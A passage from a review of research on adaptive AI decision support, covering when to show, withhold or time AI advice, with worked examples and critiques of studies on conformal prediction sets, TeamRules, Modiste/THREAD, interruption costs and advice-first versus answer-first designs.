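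Adaptive Recommendation is the only one of the three designs that withholds the recommendation. On questions where the person's estimated chance of being right was higher than the AI's but the AI was right, this group did significantly worse than the other two because its participants never saw the correct answer. They were also the least likely to agree with the AI when its recommendation did appear. Ma and colleagues suggest that people who often couldn't see a recommendation got used to doing without one. This is the opposite of the scarcity effect that Noti and Chen reported.

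In the surveys, trust in the AI, confidence, satisfaction, sense of autonomy and willingness to use the system again were similar across the groups with AI help. However, participants found Direct Display and Adaptive Workflow more complex than a plain confidence score. In Direct Display, about a quarter said they ignored the estimates, and nearly as many doubted that a program could judge their ability, including one who said, "The AI did not actually know about me."

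### Showing several possible answers, or none

A system can also predict which questions people in general will get right, without modelling each user. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, did this for image recognition, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Their system supported people by showing them a short list of possible labels.

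The lists come from a technique called conformal prediction. In its simplest version, a designer runs the model on a held-out set of images and records the probability it gave each image's true label. The designer then finds the cut-off that 90% of those probabilities exceed. For a new image, the system lists every label above the cut-off, and the list will contain the true label about 90% of the time. But the lists get long when the model is unsure. One version listed more than 15 labels for a fifth of the images.

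Babbar and colleagues addressed this by giving no advice on some images. They trained the model with an extra output, meaning "leave this to the person", and rewarded it for using that output on images the person would get right. The training used a simulated person with 70% accuracy, after they found that 20 real participants averaged 69%. They call this step deferral, but in their user study the person chose the final label for every image, so it works as a policy for when to show advice.

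Withholding advice on some images shortens the lists on the rest. The model tends to withhold advice where its confidence is low, and those images lower the cut-off for including a label. Without them, the cut-off rises and fewer wrong labels make the lists. With the version of the technique used in the user studies, withholding advice on 20% of images shortened the average list on the others from 3.75 labels to 2.36.

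In the first of those studies, thirty people labelled 18 images. Half of the people saw the model's top answer and half saw a list. Those with lists rated the help as more useful and trusted the model more, but both groups scored 76%. This is disappointing for lists, because Babbar and colleagues had picked the images so that whenever the top answer was wrong, the list contained the right one.

In the second study, 60 people labelled 15 images. One group got a list for every image, while the other got shorter lists for 12 images and no advice for three. The second group was significantly more accurate (76% versus 67%) and reported more trust in the model.

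The choice of images makes this result hard to generalise. On the 12 images where both groups saw advice, both lists always contained the true label, and the selective group's list was always shorter. On the three images where the selective group saw no advice, the constant group's list never contained the true label. The experiment therefore tests a policy that withholds only misleading advice, which no real policy can guarantee.

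It does show how strongly a bad list can mislead people. On those three images, 93% of the constant group's answers were wrong labels taken from the list. The selective group saw no list for these images because the policy predicted that people would do well without one, but Babbar and colleagues' averages imply that they got only about 28% right. Withholding the list still helped, because people did even worse with it.

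### When the estimate is wrong or out of date

Even with perfect estimates of how likely the AI and the person are to be right, the system will often favour the wrong one, because the estimates are only probabilities. If the AI has an 80% chance of being right and the person 70%, the system should favour the AI, but the AI will still be wrong one time in five. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, when the AI was wrong, participants did much worse if the AI had the higher estimate than if they had the higher estimate themselves. Any policy that nudges people towards whichever is more likely to be right will have some of this effect.

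Errors in estimating a person's accuracy do more harm when the gap between the person's accuracy and the AI's is wide. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time on some kind of question and the AI 70%, but the system estimates the person's accuracy at 65% and so shows the advice. If the person adopts 60% of the AI answers that differ from their own, their accuracy drops to 74%. If their true accuracy were 72%, showing the advice would lower it by only 1.2 points. Small errors in the estimate mostly change the system's choice in close cases, where the choice matters least. Large errors, such as treating a specialist like an average user, are more dangerous because they can also change the choice when the gap is wide.

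Showing people the estimate adds another risk, because a figure that is too low could lead someone to give up a correct answer. Five of the 59 participants in Direct Display said that a low figure made them less confident. Partly for this reason, Ma and colleagues prefer the two adaptive designs, which change what the person sees without showing the estimate.

Estimates also become outdated as people change. Ma and colleagues fitted each person's rules once and kept them fixed for the remaining 20 questions, assuming that people don't change much in a short session if they never learn the correct answers. Noti and Chen's participants did change under those conditions, and the assumption would be even less likely to hold over weeks of real use.

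Updating the rules is hard because the system needs unaided answers to refit them, and Adaptive Workflow collects those only on questions where it already rates the person above the AI. On other questions, the AI's answer appears first. Someone who improves on those questions would therefore have trouble showing it and would keep getting advice first. A designer could fix this by occasionally asking for an unaided answer on such questions, but that would sometimes withhold useful help.

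A new user has no past decisions to learn from. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* that collecting such data for every form of support is unrealistic, so they learn about each person during use. Ma and colleagues start with 20 questions, a workable compromise for a task with five facts and two possible answers. They doubt that if-then rules would suit text or images, and they don't know whether the method would capture an expert's ability.

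### Predicting whether the person will listen

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) describes the first version of TeamRules, published two years before the version in the previous section. It also uses a forecast of whether the person will accept advice, but it learns what advice to give, whereas Ma and colleagues' system only chooses how to present an existing AI's answers.

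The system gives advice as short rules, such as "if the applicant has fewer than a certain number of satisfactory accounts, predict default". In deployment, it advises only if one of its rules covers the case and it predicts at least a 50% chance that the person will accept advice that contradicts them. Neither check uses the person's answer to the current question, although the prediction can use their stated confidence.

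To train the system, a designer needs the person's own decisions on a set of past cases, how confident they were, and whether they accepted advice that contradicted them. The training program then searches for the set of rules with the lowest total loss:

total loss = sum over all training cases of [p × (1 if the resulting decision is wrong, otherwise 0) + α × (1 if the advice contradicts the person, otherwise 0)]

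p is the probability that the person accepts advice that contradicts their own answer on that case. The "resulting decision" is the rule's answer if a rule covers the case, and the person's own answer otherwise. α (alpha) is the penalty for making the person resolve one disagreement, as a fraction of the penalty for one wrong decision.

Suppose the person is wrong on a case, α is 0.1 and p is 0.8. With no rule, the case adds 0.8 to the loss. A rule that gives the right answer reduces this to the penalty of 0.1, so it is worth having. If p is only 0.05, the same rule raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.1, and the program will tend to leave it out. Weighting by p also means that a rule's accuracy has little effect on the loss where the person is unlikely to listen.

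The search starts with no rules, which leaves every decision to the person. At each step, the program picks a training case, favouring those that add most to the loss, and adds or removes a rule to fix that case. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that makes the rules worse, which helps it avoid settling on a mediocre set. This method is called simulated annealing.

All the people in the tests were simulated. Each was accurate on some cases and weak on others, and belonged to one of three types. "Rational" people accepted advice exactly where they were weak. "Irrational" people accepted it only where they were strong. "Neutral" people were in between, and Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that they may resemble real experts most. The table gives the error rates on loan data with no penalty for disagreements. BRS always advises, and HyRS considers the person's past decisions but not whether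 they would accept the advice.

| Simulated person | Alone | TeamRules | HyRS | BRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 22.9% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| Neutral | 22.9% | 21.1% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Irrational | 22.0% | 22.0% | 25.2% | 41.2% |

TeamRules is mainly useful for avoiding harm. Constant advice nearly doubled the irrational person's errors, and TeamRules prevented this by withholding advice. For the neutral person, who matters most in practice, it reduced errors by only 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points across the five datasets. For rational people, constant advice did better than TeamRules on three of the five datasets, because they can judge for themselves when to follow it.

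TeamRules had a larger lead in tests where the score included a penalty for disagreements. Some of this lead comes from the scoring itself, because TeamRules minimises the penalty and the other two methods do not account for it.

The simulated people were also unusually easy for an AI to complement. On the loan data, they guessed at random in cases where a simple statistical model was confident and were always right in the rest. Real people's weaknesses rarely match a model's strengths so closely, as Ma and colleagues' income task illustrates.

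In these comparisons, TeamRules had perfect information about which advice each person would accept. When Wolczynski and colleagues instead used forecasts learned from limited data, which were 60% to 85% accurate depending on the type of person, TeamRules performed worse but generally still beat HyRS. This suggests that modest forecasting errors may not erase its advantage. To handle habits that change after training, the 2024 paper by Wolczynski and colleagues proposes monitoring performance and retraining the system when performance drops. This works only if true outcomes arrive reasonably soon, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was good.

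### Mistakes people won't give up

The irrational person in the table still makes all their original mistakes. Those mistakes are all on cases where they reject advice, so TeamRules never offers corrections. Real people can also reject advice when they are confidently wrong, and a system that advises only where acceptance is likely will tend to leave those errors uncorrected.

The 50% threshold makes this needlessly worse. Suppose a doctor makes eight confident mistakes and accepts contradictory advice on such cases 15% of the time. If the AI is right on all eight, showing its advice would correct 1.2 mistakes on average. With a penalty of 0.1 per disagreement, the eight interruptions are equivalent to 0.8 mistakes, so the advice is worth showing, but the threshold would hide it in all eight cases.

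The 2024 version replaces the threshold with the expected-value test described in the previous section. That test would show the advice here, but it needs the person's answer first. Two other changes bear on stubborn errors. The new version lets the organisation assign different losses to false alarms and misses, so a potentially fatal oversight can justify advice that the person will probably reject. It also treats acceptance as depending partly on a rule's confidence, the share of past cases it got right, so the system can look for rules strong enough to change a confident person's mind.

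This helps only where such rules exist. Wolczynski and colleagues found that every advisor they tested had difficulty adding value when the person was very skilled or very confident. If a confident person is wrong on a case where the AI's confidence is only moderate, the system has no advice the person is likely to accept, and the mistake will usually go uncorrected.

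## How can a system learn one person's needs while weighing accuracy against cost?

TeamRules and the system from Ma and colleagues both need a record of a person's decisions before they can help. Bhatt and colleagues built a system that starts without such a record and learns from the person's answers as they work.

For each form of support, the system estimates how often this person gets this kind of question wrong when they have that support, and it favours the form with the lowest estimate. This applies the net-gain rule directly, without estimating whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. If someone tends to follow bad advice on maths or ignore good advice on biology, those mistakes raise their error rate with advice, so the system doesn't need to predict separately how they will react. The approach also works for support that involves no AI, such as a summary of how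 other people answered.

The paper has two versions with different aims. In the April 2023 version, an algorithm called THREAD trades accuracy against the cost of showing help, and Modiste is the interface people use. In the version published at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Modiste is the name of the whole tool, and its main method minimises only error.

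### How the system learns from each answer

Both versions repeat the same steps on every question:

1. The system converts the question into a pair of coordinates, so that similar questions lie close together on a map.
2. It chooses a form of support.
3. The person sees the question with that support and answers.
4. The system compares the answer with the correct one and records an error of 1 if the person was wrong and 0 if they were right.
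5. It updates its estimates of the person's error rate under each form of support and uses them to choose again.

All the estimates start at 0.5. For text questions, the coordinates come from an OpenAI model that turns each question into 1,536 numbers, which a second program reduces to two. Questions on the same topic end up close together, although the system receives no topic labels.

Learning which assistance to show a person is a contextual bandit problem, because the system observes only the result of the option it picked. If someone answers a biology question correctly with a language model's help, the system has no record of whether they would have been right alone. It has to estimate that from similar questions on which it withheld help.

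Bhatt and colleagues tried two ways of making the estimates. The first was LinUCB, an algorithm that other researchers had used to recommend news articles. It keeps one set of weights for each form of support and multiplies them by a question's coordinates to predict the error rate. With two forms of support, the border between questions with help and questions without it is therefore a straight line across the map, which doesn't fit someone who needs help in two opposite corners and nowhere in between.

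The second method, nearest neighbours, estimates a person's error rate with the language model on a new question. It finds the eight most similar questions the person has already answered with the model and takes the share they got wrong. If they got two of the eight wrong, the estimate is 25%. It can draw a border of any shape, but the result is often patchy.

### Why the system sometimes has to try the worse option

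A person may get their first two biology questions wrong with the model's help just by bad luck. A system that always chose the form of support with the lowest estimated error might then stop offering the model's help on biology and never discover that its estimate was wrong. The system therefore has to explore by sometimes choosing an option that currently looks worse.

LinUCB explores by treating each option as somewhat better than its estimate, with the largest increase where the system has few results. The nearest-neighbour method collects results during a warm-up of 25 questions, then continues to explore at a low rate. In simulations, LinUCB generally did better with more exploration, and the nearest-neighbour method with less.

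A system has few chances to explore in a short session. Bandit algorithms usually learn from thousands of rounds, but Bhatt and colleagues gave each person only 60 knowledge questions or 100 images, because a typical online study lasts 20 to 40 minutes. A warm-up of 25 questions takes up over 40% of a 60-question session, yet it yields only about three results per combination when spread evenly over four topics and two forms of support. Even eight right-or-wrong results give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of up to 18 percentage points. A system with so little data can find large differences in what a person needs, but it will often get small ones wrong.

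### Putting a price on help

THREAD gives each form of support a cost. The person who sets up the system chooses the number, which could stand for money, time or effort. The algorithm then picks the form of support with the smallest value of

λ × error + (1 − λ) × cost

λ (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much accuracy matters. At λ = 1, the system ignores cost, and at λ = 0, it ignores accuracy and always picks the cheapest option.

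One of the simulated users in the 2023 version, based on pilot data, has these error rates on four topics:

| | First topic | Second topic | Third topic | Fourth topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| With a language model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Showing the model has a cost of 0.1, and working alone has a cost of 0. The system chooses the option with the smaller value. On the third topic, working alone has a value of 0.5λ and using the model has a value of 0.1 × (1 − λ), so the system shows the model when λ is above 1/6. On the fourth topic, the values are 0.3λ and 0.1λ + 0.1 × (1 − λ), so the system shows the model when λ is above 1/3. On the first topic, the model makes this person less accurate, so the system never shows it. On the second, the error rates are equal with and without the model, so the system hides the model if cost has any weight.

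If the four topics are equally common, the averages work out as follows:

| λ | Topics where the model appears | Average error | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 30% | 0 |
| 0.25 | Third | 17.5% | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | Third and fourth | 12.5% | 0.05 |
| No rule, model always shown | All four | 17.5% | 0.1 |

Showing this person the model's advice on every topic has four times the cost of showing it only on the third, but gives the same accuracy because the harm on the first topic cancels the benefit on the fourth.

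When working alone has no cost, the rule is simpler. The system shows help if it lowers the error rate by more than cost × (1 − λ) ÷ λ. With a cost of 0.1 and λ at 0.5, help has to prevent more than one mistake per ten questions. Cost and λ therefore combine into a single threshold, which a designer can raise by either increasing the cost or decreasing λ. Unlike TeamRules, THREAD applies the cost every time it shows advice, even when the advice confirms the person's view.

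### Choosing λ with simulated users

The designer wants the lowest-cost policy that doesn't sacrifice too much accuracy. Bhatt and colleagues required the error rate in their simulations to stay within five percentage points of the lowest the person could achieve. Nobody can calculate the lowest cost that meets this limit for a new user, so they used simulated users.

They recruited 20 people, ten for each task, and gave them a random form of support on each question. They then built a simulated user from each person's error rates by topic. A designer can run THREAD on these users with many values of λ to see which works best for each. For the simulated user above, the best value with nearest neighbours was 0.25. That agrees with the table, where showing the model on the third topic alone leaves an error rate exactly five points above the minimum of 12.5%. With LinUCB, the best value for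 the same user was 0.7, so λ has to suit the estimator as well as the person.

Because the best λ differed across simulated users, Bhatt and colleagues considered three ways of picking a value for real people: the most likely value, a likely value that also keeps cost low, and the most conservative value, which gives accuracy the most weight. For the knowledge questions, these gave values of 0.95 and 1 for LinUCB and roughly 0.65 to 0.9 for nearest neighbours. When the cost of help is 0.1, those values mean that the model has to lower a person's error rate by between zero and about five points. For the images, where they set the cost at 0.5, the threshold was as high as 17 points.

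### What the simulations found

The 2023 version includes three invented users for the knowledge task. User A is weak on two topics where the model helps a lot. The model helps user B a lot on one topic but hurts them badly on another. It helps user C on two topics and hurts them on one, and user C does badly on the last topic with or without it. The figures show the error rate over the last ten of 100 questions, with the average cost in brackets.

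| | Alone | Model always shown | LinUCB | Nearest neighbours | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 45% (0) | 14% (0.1) | 15% (0.05) | 14% (0.04) | 13% (0.05) |
| User B | 33% (0) | 30% (0.1) | 19% (0.05) | 13% (0.03) | 13% (0.03) |
| User C | 51% (0) | 45% (0.1) | 39% (0.06) | 33% (0.05) | 30% (0.05) |

Showing advice selectively reduced both cost and errors for users B and C. For user A, it reduced only cost, because always showing advice was already nearly as accurate as possible. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Bhatt and colleagues tried a range of values for λ and picked the best one for each invented user.

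The 2025 version sorts simulated users into three types: those who do about equally well with any form of support, those who do best with the same form on every question, and those who need different forms on different questions. For the first type, every policy was within about one percentage point of the best possible, so learning could help them little. The third type gained most from learning. On knowledge questions, their error rate was 12 points above the best possible when they always saw the model's output, and 22 points above it when they never did. Nearest neighbours cut the gap to 5 points and LinUCB cut it to 7.

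A population-wide policy, which applies the majority vote of ten previously learned policies to everyone, left the third type 12 points above their minimum, no better than constant display. The second type also had less excess error with nearest neighbours (5 points, compared with 18 or 19 for the policies that didn't adapt), but individual results varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant.

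### Images that nobody could label alone

In the 2025 version, 30 people recruited online labelled images of birds, cats, deer, frogs and horses. Bhatt and colleagues blurred every image except those of birds. They offered two forms of support, each designed to help with only two animals. A simulated AI model labelled cats and deer correctly and everything else incorrectly. A chart of labels from about 50 other people was informative for horses and frogs. The best policy was therefore to show no support for birds, the AI's label for cats and deer, and the chart for horses and frogs.

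The nearest-neighbour system largely learned this within 100 images. Over the last ten images, its users made significantly fewer errors than every other group, including the LinUCB and population-wide policy groups (p < 0.001 for each comparison). The differences were large enough to detect even though each policy's result comes from only 50 answers, ten from each of five people.

This is good evidence that a bandit can quickly learn a useful display policy from real people's answers, but weaker evidence for personalisation, because everyone in this task needed the same support on the same images. A single policy for everyone, built from more data, could in principle have done as well.

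In an earlier attempt with only three kinds of animal, participants worked out which ones were always blurry and used that to guess the label. Bhatt and colleagues switched to five kinds to prevent this.

### Knowledge questions, where constant display did as well

The other 50 participants in the 2025 version, in five groups of ten, answered 60 multiple-choice questions on elementary mathematics, high school biology, high school computer science and US foreign policy. Help came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model from 2022. Both versions of Modiste beat working alone (p < 0.01), but on average neither did better than always showing the model's output.

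With ten people per group and ten final questions each, the experiment could have missed a real difference of about ten points. But there is also good reason to expect little difference, because most participants needed the model on three topics and had to avoid being misled by it on the fourth, mathematics. In the 2023 version, the model was right on 87% to 91% of the questions in the first three topics and on 29% in mathematics, where Bhatt and colleagues had deliberately lowered its accuracy.

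Participants could learn when to rely on the model without a display policy. They saw the topic of each question, and after each answer they learned whether they and the model had been right. One participant reported "actively not choosing to agree with the AI on any math" while relying on it heavily for other topics. Hiding the model's advice on mathematics questions adds little for someone who already ignores it there. The people classifying birds in Vaccaro and colleagues' example probably also learned when to ignore the model.

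Nearest neighbours did reduce the variation between people, which could matter to an organisation trying to avoid very poor results for a few users. It also learned different policies for different people, often leaving those who were good at mathematics to answer without the model.

### What happened to cost

The 2023 human experiments had 125 participants, 45 with images and 80 with knowledge questions, because they tested several values of λ. The 80 people in the 2025 version may well be a subset of them, since a footnote in that version still refers to 125 recruits. The two versions therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

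Bhatt and colleagues plot each participant's accuracy against the cost of the help they received. They report that THREAD traded accuracy against cost, but that its comparison with the simpler policies was less clear than in the simulations. They give no overall figure for how much THREAD reduced cost at a given accuracy.

Bhatt and colleagues chose three participants on the knowledge questions to show how people differ, so the three may not be typical. Without help, the first got every biology question right, and the second got every biology and computer science question wrong. Both ended with an error rate of 20% and an average cost of 0.05, meaning they saw the model on half of their last ten questions. The third was weak on everything except foreign policy, saw the model on nine of the last ten, and had an error rate of 30%.

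The first two participants used a version with λ set to 1, which ignores cost. Their cost was still lower because the system, in minimising errors, hid the model wherever it seemed not to help. So at least part of the saving in 2023 didn't depend on the cost rule, and a system that minimises error alone, like the one in the 2025 version, would achieve it too.

λ mattered less for real people than for simulated ones. Bhatt and colleagues take this as a sign that their simulations left out aspects of human behaviour, such as different ways of relying on help. On the knowledge questions, the settings themselves may be a sufficient explanation. They required an improvement of between zero and five points, and the system couldn't measure any improvement that precisely from 60 answers. It would often make the same choices under every setting.

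For some participants, the system never found a good policy. Bhatt and colleagues suspected that people who rely on help unwisely are harder for the system to learn about. They scored participants on how often they agreed with the support when it was right and disagreed when it was wrong. On the knowledge questions, people with higher scores made fewer errors at the end (correlations of -0.47 for nearest neighbours and -0.59 for LinUCB). However, anyone who agrees with a correct answer has answered correctly, so the score partly measures accuracy. The correlation would appear even if unwise reliance had no effect on the system's learning.

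### Feedback, change and better models

Modiste can update its estimates only after it receives the correct answer, which it got immediately in these experiments. In decisions about loans or pretrial detention, the answer may come years later or not at all. Bhatt and colleagues leave delayed feedback to future work. For now, the method best suits tasks whose answers are already known, such as training exercises.

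Immediate feedback also helped participants learn when to trust the support while the system was learning about them, so an error on the tenth question might not predict much about how they would handle the fiftieth. The nearest-neighbour method uses the eight most similar questions from the whole session and gives old and recent answers equal weight. Discarding old answers would help it adapt as the person changes, but would leave it with even less data.

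A person's needs are harder to learn when the system can offer more forms of support. When Bhatt and colleagues gave simulated users four or five options instead of two or three, the system needed more questions to learn a good policy. They also warn that people may struggle with too many kinds of help.

Today's language models would answer nearly all of these school-level questions correctly, so the pattern of strengths and weaknesses in the experiment is out of date. With a current model, always showing the answer would be close to ideal for accuracy on these questions, and cost would be the only reason to hide it. The algorithm doesn't depend on any particular model, but it is useful only on tasks where the best support still varies from question to question.

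### How much time does help take?

Bhatt and colleagues assumed the costs of 0.1 and 0.5 without measuring what seeing the help cost anyone, and other researchers have since assumed costs too. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) gave people puzzles with a budget that shrank by 1 cent per second and by another 5 cents each time the AI intervened. Participants felt this cost, but the experimenters had set it. *More Than Irrational* (2025) assigned a cost to interventions by an AI that helps simulated users find a goal. The AI learned to leave users with good memories mostly alone and to give more hints to those who forgot more.

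A few studies have measured how AI advice affects the time people take. In *World of ScoreCraft* (2025), sleep technologists took 1.9 seconds to label each short stretch of a sleep recording without recommendations and 2.0 seconds with them, but 2.2 seconds when the recommendation was wrong. The 9-second delay in Swaroop and colleagues' pilot studies was much longer.

One can compare these delays with the gain in accuracy by counting correct answers per minute. People in those pilots took 66 seconds per question without help. Someone who is right 70% of the time at that pace would have to reach 79.5% to make up for the 9-second delay. That gain of 9.5 points is close to the threshold THREAD applies with a cost of 0.1 and λ at 0.5. With the sleep technologists' times and the same 70% accuracy, a gain of 3.7 points would be enough. A cost of 0.1 is therefore plausible for some tasks and too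 high for others, and a designer would need to time people on the actual task to set it. Correct answers per minute is the wrong measure if a mistake is far more serious than a delay.

The delay also depends on the form of support. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that every kind of assistance it tested slowed raters. Search results alone took the longest, possibly because people read them carefully. *Less or More* (2025) found that explaining an AI's recommendation on a very small device made people slower to choose it, but a structured explanation added less than half as much time as an unstructured one. Showing structured explanations only some of the time did not reduce the delay further. These differences suggest that a system should set a separate penalty for each form of support. In the image experiment, THREAD applied the same penalty to a single AI label as to a chart of 50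 people's labels, which probably takes longer to read.

People can sometimes use unrequested help faster than help they asked for. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day study of programmers, people took an average of 45.4 seconds to interpret suggestions in chats the AI had started, compared with 101.4 seconds in chats they had started themselves. However, the AI mostly offered changes that were ready to apply, while people who asked for help more often got example code to study. The result shows that people can deal quickly with an interruption that offers a convenient answer, but not that interrupting them saves time.

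### When people switch the help off

The time people spend on advice doesn't measure how much it annoys them. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), ten people played a game with an AI assistant that commented on their moves. Four complained about the interruptions, one of them because the assistant responded to every change before they had finished. The players rarely objected to what it told them, and several liked its explanations when they had asked for them.

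This suggests the cost depends on the moment as well as the content. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a coding assistant that withholds suggestions while a programmer is typing fast, making many corrections or dealing with many errors. THREAD's cost is the same at every moment, so it can't take timing into account.

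Annoyed people may also turn the assistant off, and then it can't help on any later question. *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication* (Mayer and Steyvers, 2025) studied this with 198 people and a deliberately annoying assistant. Participants watched moving grids and judged which column produced the most black squares, on 40 trials of varying difficulty. The assistant was right 80% of the time. Some participants had to request its help, while others got pop-ups on every trial, on a random half or on the hardest half. Each pop-up made participants wait 6 seconds before they could respond, and the AI's answer took another 6 seconds to load.

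The more pop-ups people had seen recently, the more likely they were to turn the assistant off. They tended to turn it back on when trials got hard. They also followed its advice too much on easy trials and too little on hard ones. People in the groups with AI gave fewer correct answers per minute than those without it, although Mayer and Steyvers calculate that well-chosen use would have produced more than working alone. The built-in delays make this loss of productivity unsurprising, and the finding about recent pop-ups is more useful.

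UC Irvine's *Beyond Accuracy*, an abstract for two talks in October 2025, describes the resulting dilemma. People are poor at judging when they need help, which is a reason to offer it unasked, but they may soon turn off an assistant that does so often.

A contextual bandit treats each question separately, so it can't account well for how help on one question affects later ones. Showing help on an easy question may look harmless, or even slightly useful, but lead the person to turn the assistant off before a hard one. To avoid this, a system has to plan over a sequence of questions, as reinforcement learning does.

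Steyvers and Mayer (2025) simulated such a planner in *When not to help*. Their model uses the simulated person's engagement instead of a fixed penalty for showing advice. Engagement ranges from 0 to 1 and is the probability that the person follows advice when it appears. Each piece of unneeded advice multiplies engagement by 0.7. When advice prevents a mistake, or the person makes one, engagement rises by 30% of the distance to 1. After five pieces of unneeded advice in a row, someone who started fully engaged has only a 17% chance of following the next one.

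In the standard simulation, the person was always right on familiar questions and right 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones, and the AI was always right. The planner gave advice only on unfamiliar questions. Its simulated users got 86.6% of questions right, compared to 83.6% with constant advice and 65.1% with none. When the person was right on only 80% of familiar questions, the best policy was to give advice every time. Withholding advice to protect engagement helped only where the person rarely needed help.

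The three-point advantage over constant advice may be an underestimate, because the simulated person recovers quickly. Three mistakes in a row raise engagement from zero to 66%. Mayer (2026), in *Please Don't Turn Me Off*, let real people turn an assistant off and on again under different advice policies, and found that they were slow to turn it back on even when it would clearly have helped. That delay matters when estimating the harm of an unwanted pop-up, because the harm includes every later question on which the person goes without help they needed.

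## Should help come earlier or later depending on difficulty and time pressure?

A system can show advice before the person answers a question (advice-first) or after (answer-first). Advice-first is usually faster because people can check the AI's answer instead of working out their own, but they can also copy it without checking. Answer-first takes longer because people have to work out an answer and then read the advice, but they can compare the advice with their own answer. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for designs that make people think before they accept advice.

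Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, attribute the danger of advice-first to anchoring, which means starting from the AI's answer and adjusting too little. In their model, a person facing a yes-or-no question combines three things:

odds of "yes" = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's answer)^β × (odds from prior belief)^γ

A rational person has all three exponents at 1, while an anchored person has a β above 1. Suppose someone has no prior leaning, the evidence favours "no" by 3 to 1, and the AI's "yes" should double the odds of "yes". A rational person's odds of "yes" are 1/3 × 2, or 2/3, so they answer "no". With a β of 2, the odds are 1/3 × 2², or 4/3, so the person follows the AI.

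### Prescribing medicine to aliens

The 2023 pilot studies by Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders on easy and hard questions. Participants prescribed medicines to fictional aliens. Each question listed an alien's symptoms and rules linking combinations of symptoms to medicines. A medicine was correct if its rule used only symptoms the alien had, and the best medicine was the correct one whose rule used the most symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but second-best one 0.5, and a wrong one 0.

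Easy and hard puzzles looked alike on the screen. In a hard puzzle, the best medicine used relatively few of the alien's symptoms, so participants had to check many other medicines to be sure none was better, whereas they could stop sooner in an easy one.

The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 30% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, which would give it a score of 0.75 on its own. Compared with people who had no help:

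| | Time per puzzle | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-first | 13 seconds less | No clear change | 48% |
| Answer-first | 9 seconds more | 0.09 higher | 14% |

Answer-first raised accuracy by 0.17 on hard puzzles but only 0.02 on easy ones, which suggests showing advice first on easy puzzles and after the user's own answer on hard ones. If half the puzzles are hard, and the changes in time are the same for both kinds, this policy would raise accuracy by about 0.085 and take 2 seconds less per puzzle than working alone. Using answer-first on every puzzle would be only slightly more accurate and take 11 seconds longer per puzzle than this policy.

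The difference in overreliance looks larger than its effect on the score. Most of the AI's imperfect advice was second-best, so people who copied it usually lost only half a point. If people copied both kinds of imperfect advice equally often, the 34-point difference in overreliance would lower accuracy by at most about 0.09.

The pilots also tested showing an explanation without a recommendation. The explanation was an intermediate symptom that led to the AI's answer. When people saw it before answering, they overrelied less than when they saw the AI's advice first and were faster than without help, but they were no more accurate.

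These were pilots of about 20 people each, and Swaroop and colleagues reported no significance tests for them. A difference of 0.17 on half the puzzles could easily shrink in a larger sample.

### What held up in the larger study

The 2024 follow-up by Swaroop and colleagues had two experiments. Participants worked with no advice, advice-first, answer-first or a random mix of the three. The AI still recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, but the rest of its recommendations were now split evenly between second-best and wrong medicines, so it would have scored 0.70 alone. The researchers created time pressure with two on-screen timers, one for the whole session and one with a suggested time for each alien.

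In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers in every other shift. After working with timers, people kept answering quickly when the timers were removed. Swaroop and colleagues interpret this as a lasting effect of time pressure, but people had also had more practice by then. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked a single 20-minute shift, either with timers throughout or without any.

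| Second experiment | Accuracy, no timers | Seconds | Overreliance | Accuracy, timers | Seconds | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice-first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Answer-first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Random mix | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

Two of the pilot findings replicated with timers: advice-first was faster than answer-first (p = .02) and led to more overreliance (p = .04). Without timers, the three groups with advice didn't differ significantly in accuracy, speed or overreliance. In the first experiment, advice-first had been faster with or without timers.

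The accuracy advantage of answer-first did not hold in the second experiment, where it was only 0.02, with or without timers, and not significant. Advice-first also did better than in the pilots. With timers, it raised accuracy from 0.51 to 0.74 and took no longer than working alone.

For people in a hurry, advice-first looks like the better default on this task. At the average speeds in the table, someone with timers would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and score about 22 points with advice-first, compared with about 22 aliens and 17 points with answer-first. But they would also lose more points to imperfect prescriptions with advice-first (about 8, compared with 5), so the better choice depends on whether an untreated patient is worse off than a badly treated one.

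Swaroop and colleagues looked at difficulty only in an exploratory analysis of the people who got the random mix under time pressure. They split these people in half by how often each person had given the AI's answer when it wasn't the best one. In the half that did this more, accuracy on hard puzzles was 55% with advice-first and 70% with answer-first. On easy puzzles, this half was equally accurate with both and faster with advice-first, as in the pilots. On hard puzzles, the other half was about as accurate with advice-first as with answer-first, and was faster with advice-first.

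The 15-point difference probably comes from about two dozen people, each with a handful of hard puzzles of each type. Splitting people by their behaviour in the same session may also exaggerate the difference. Someone who happened to copy bad advice on several hard puzzles would be more likely to be put in the first half and would also lower that half's advice-first accuracy.

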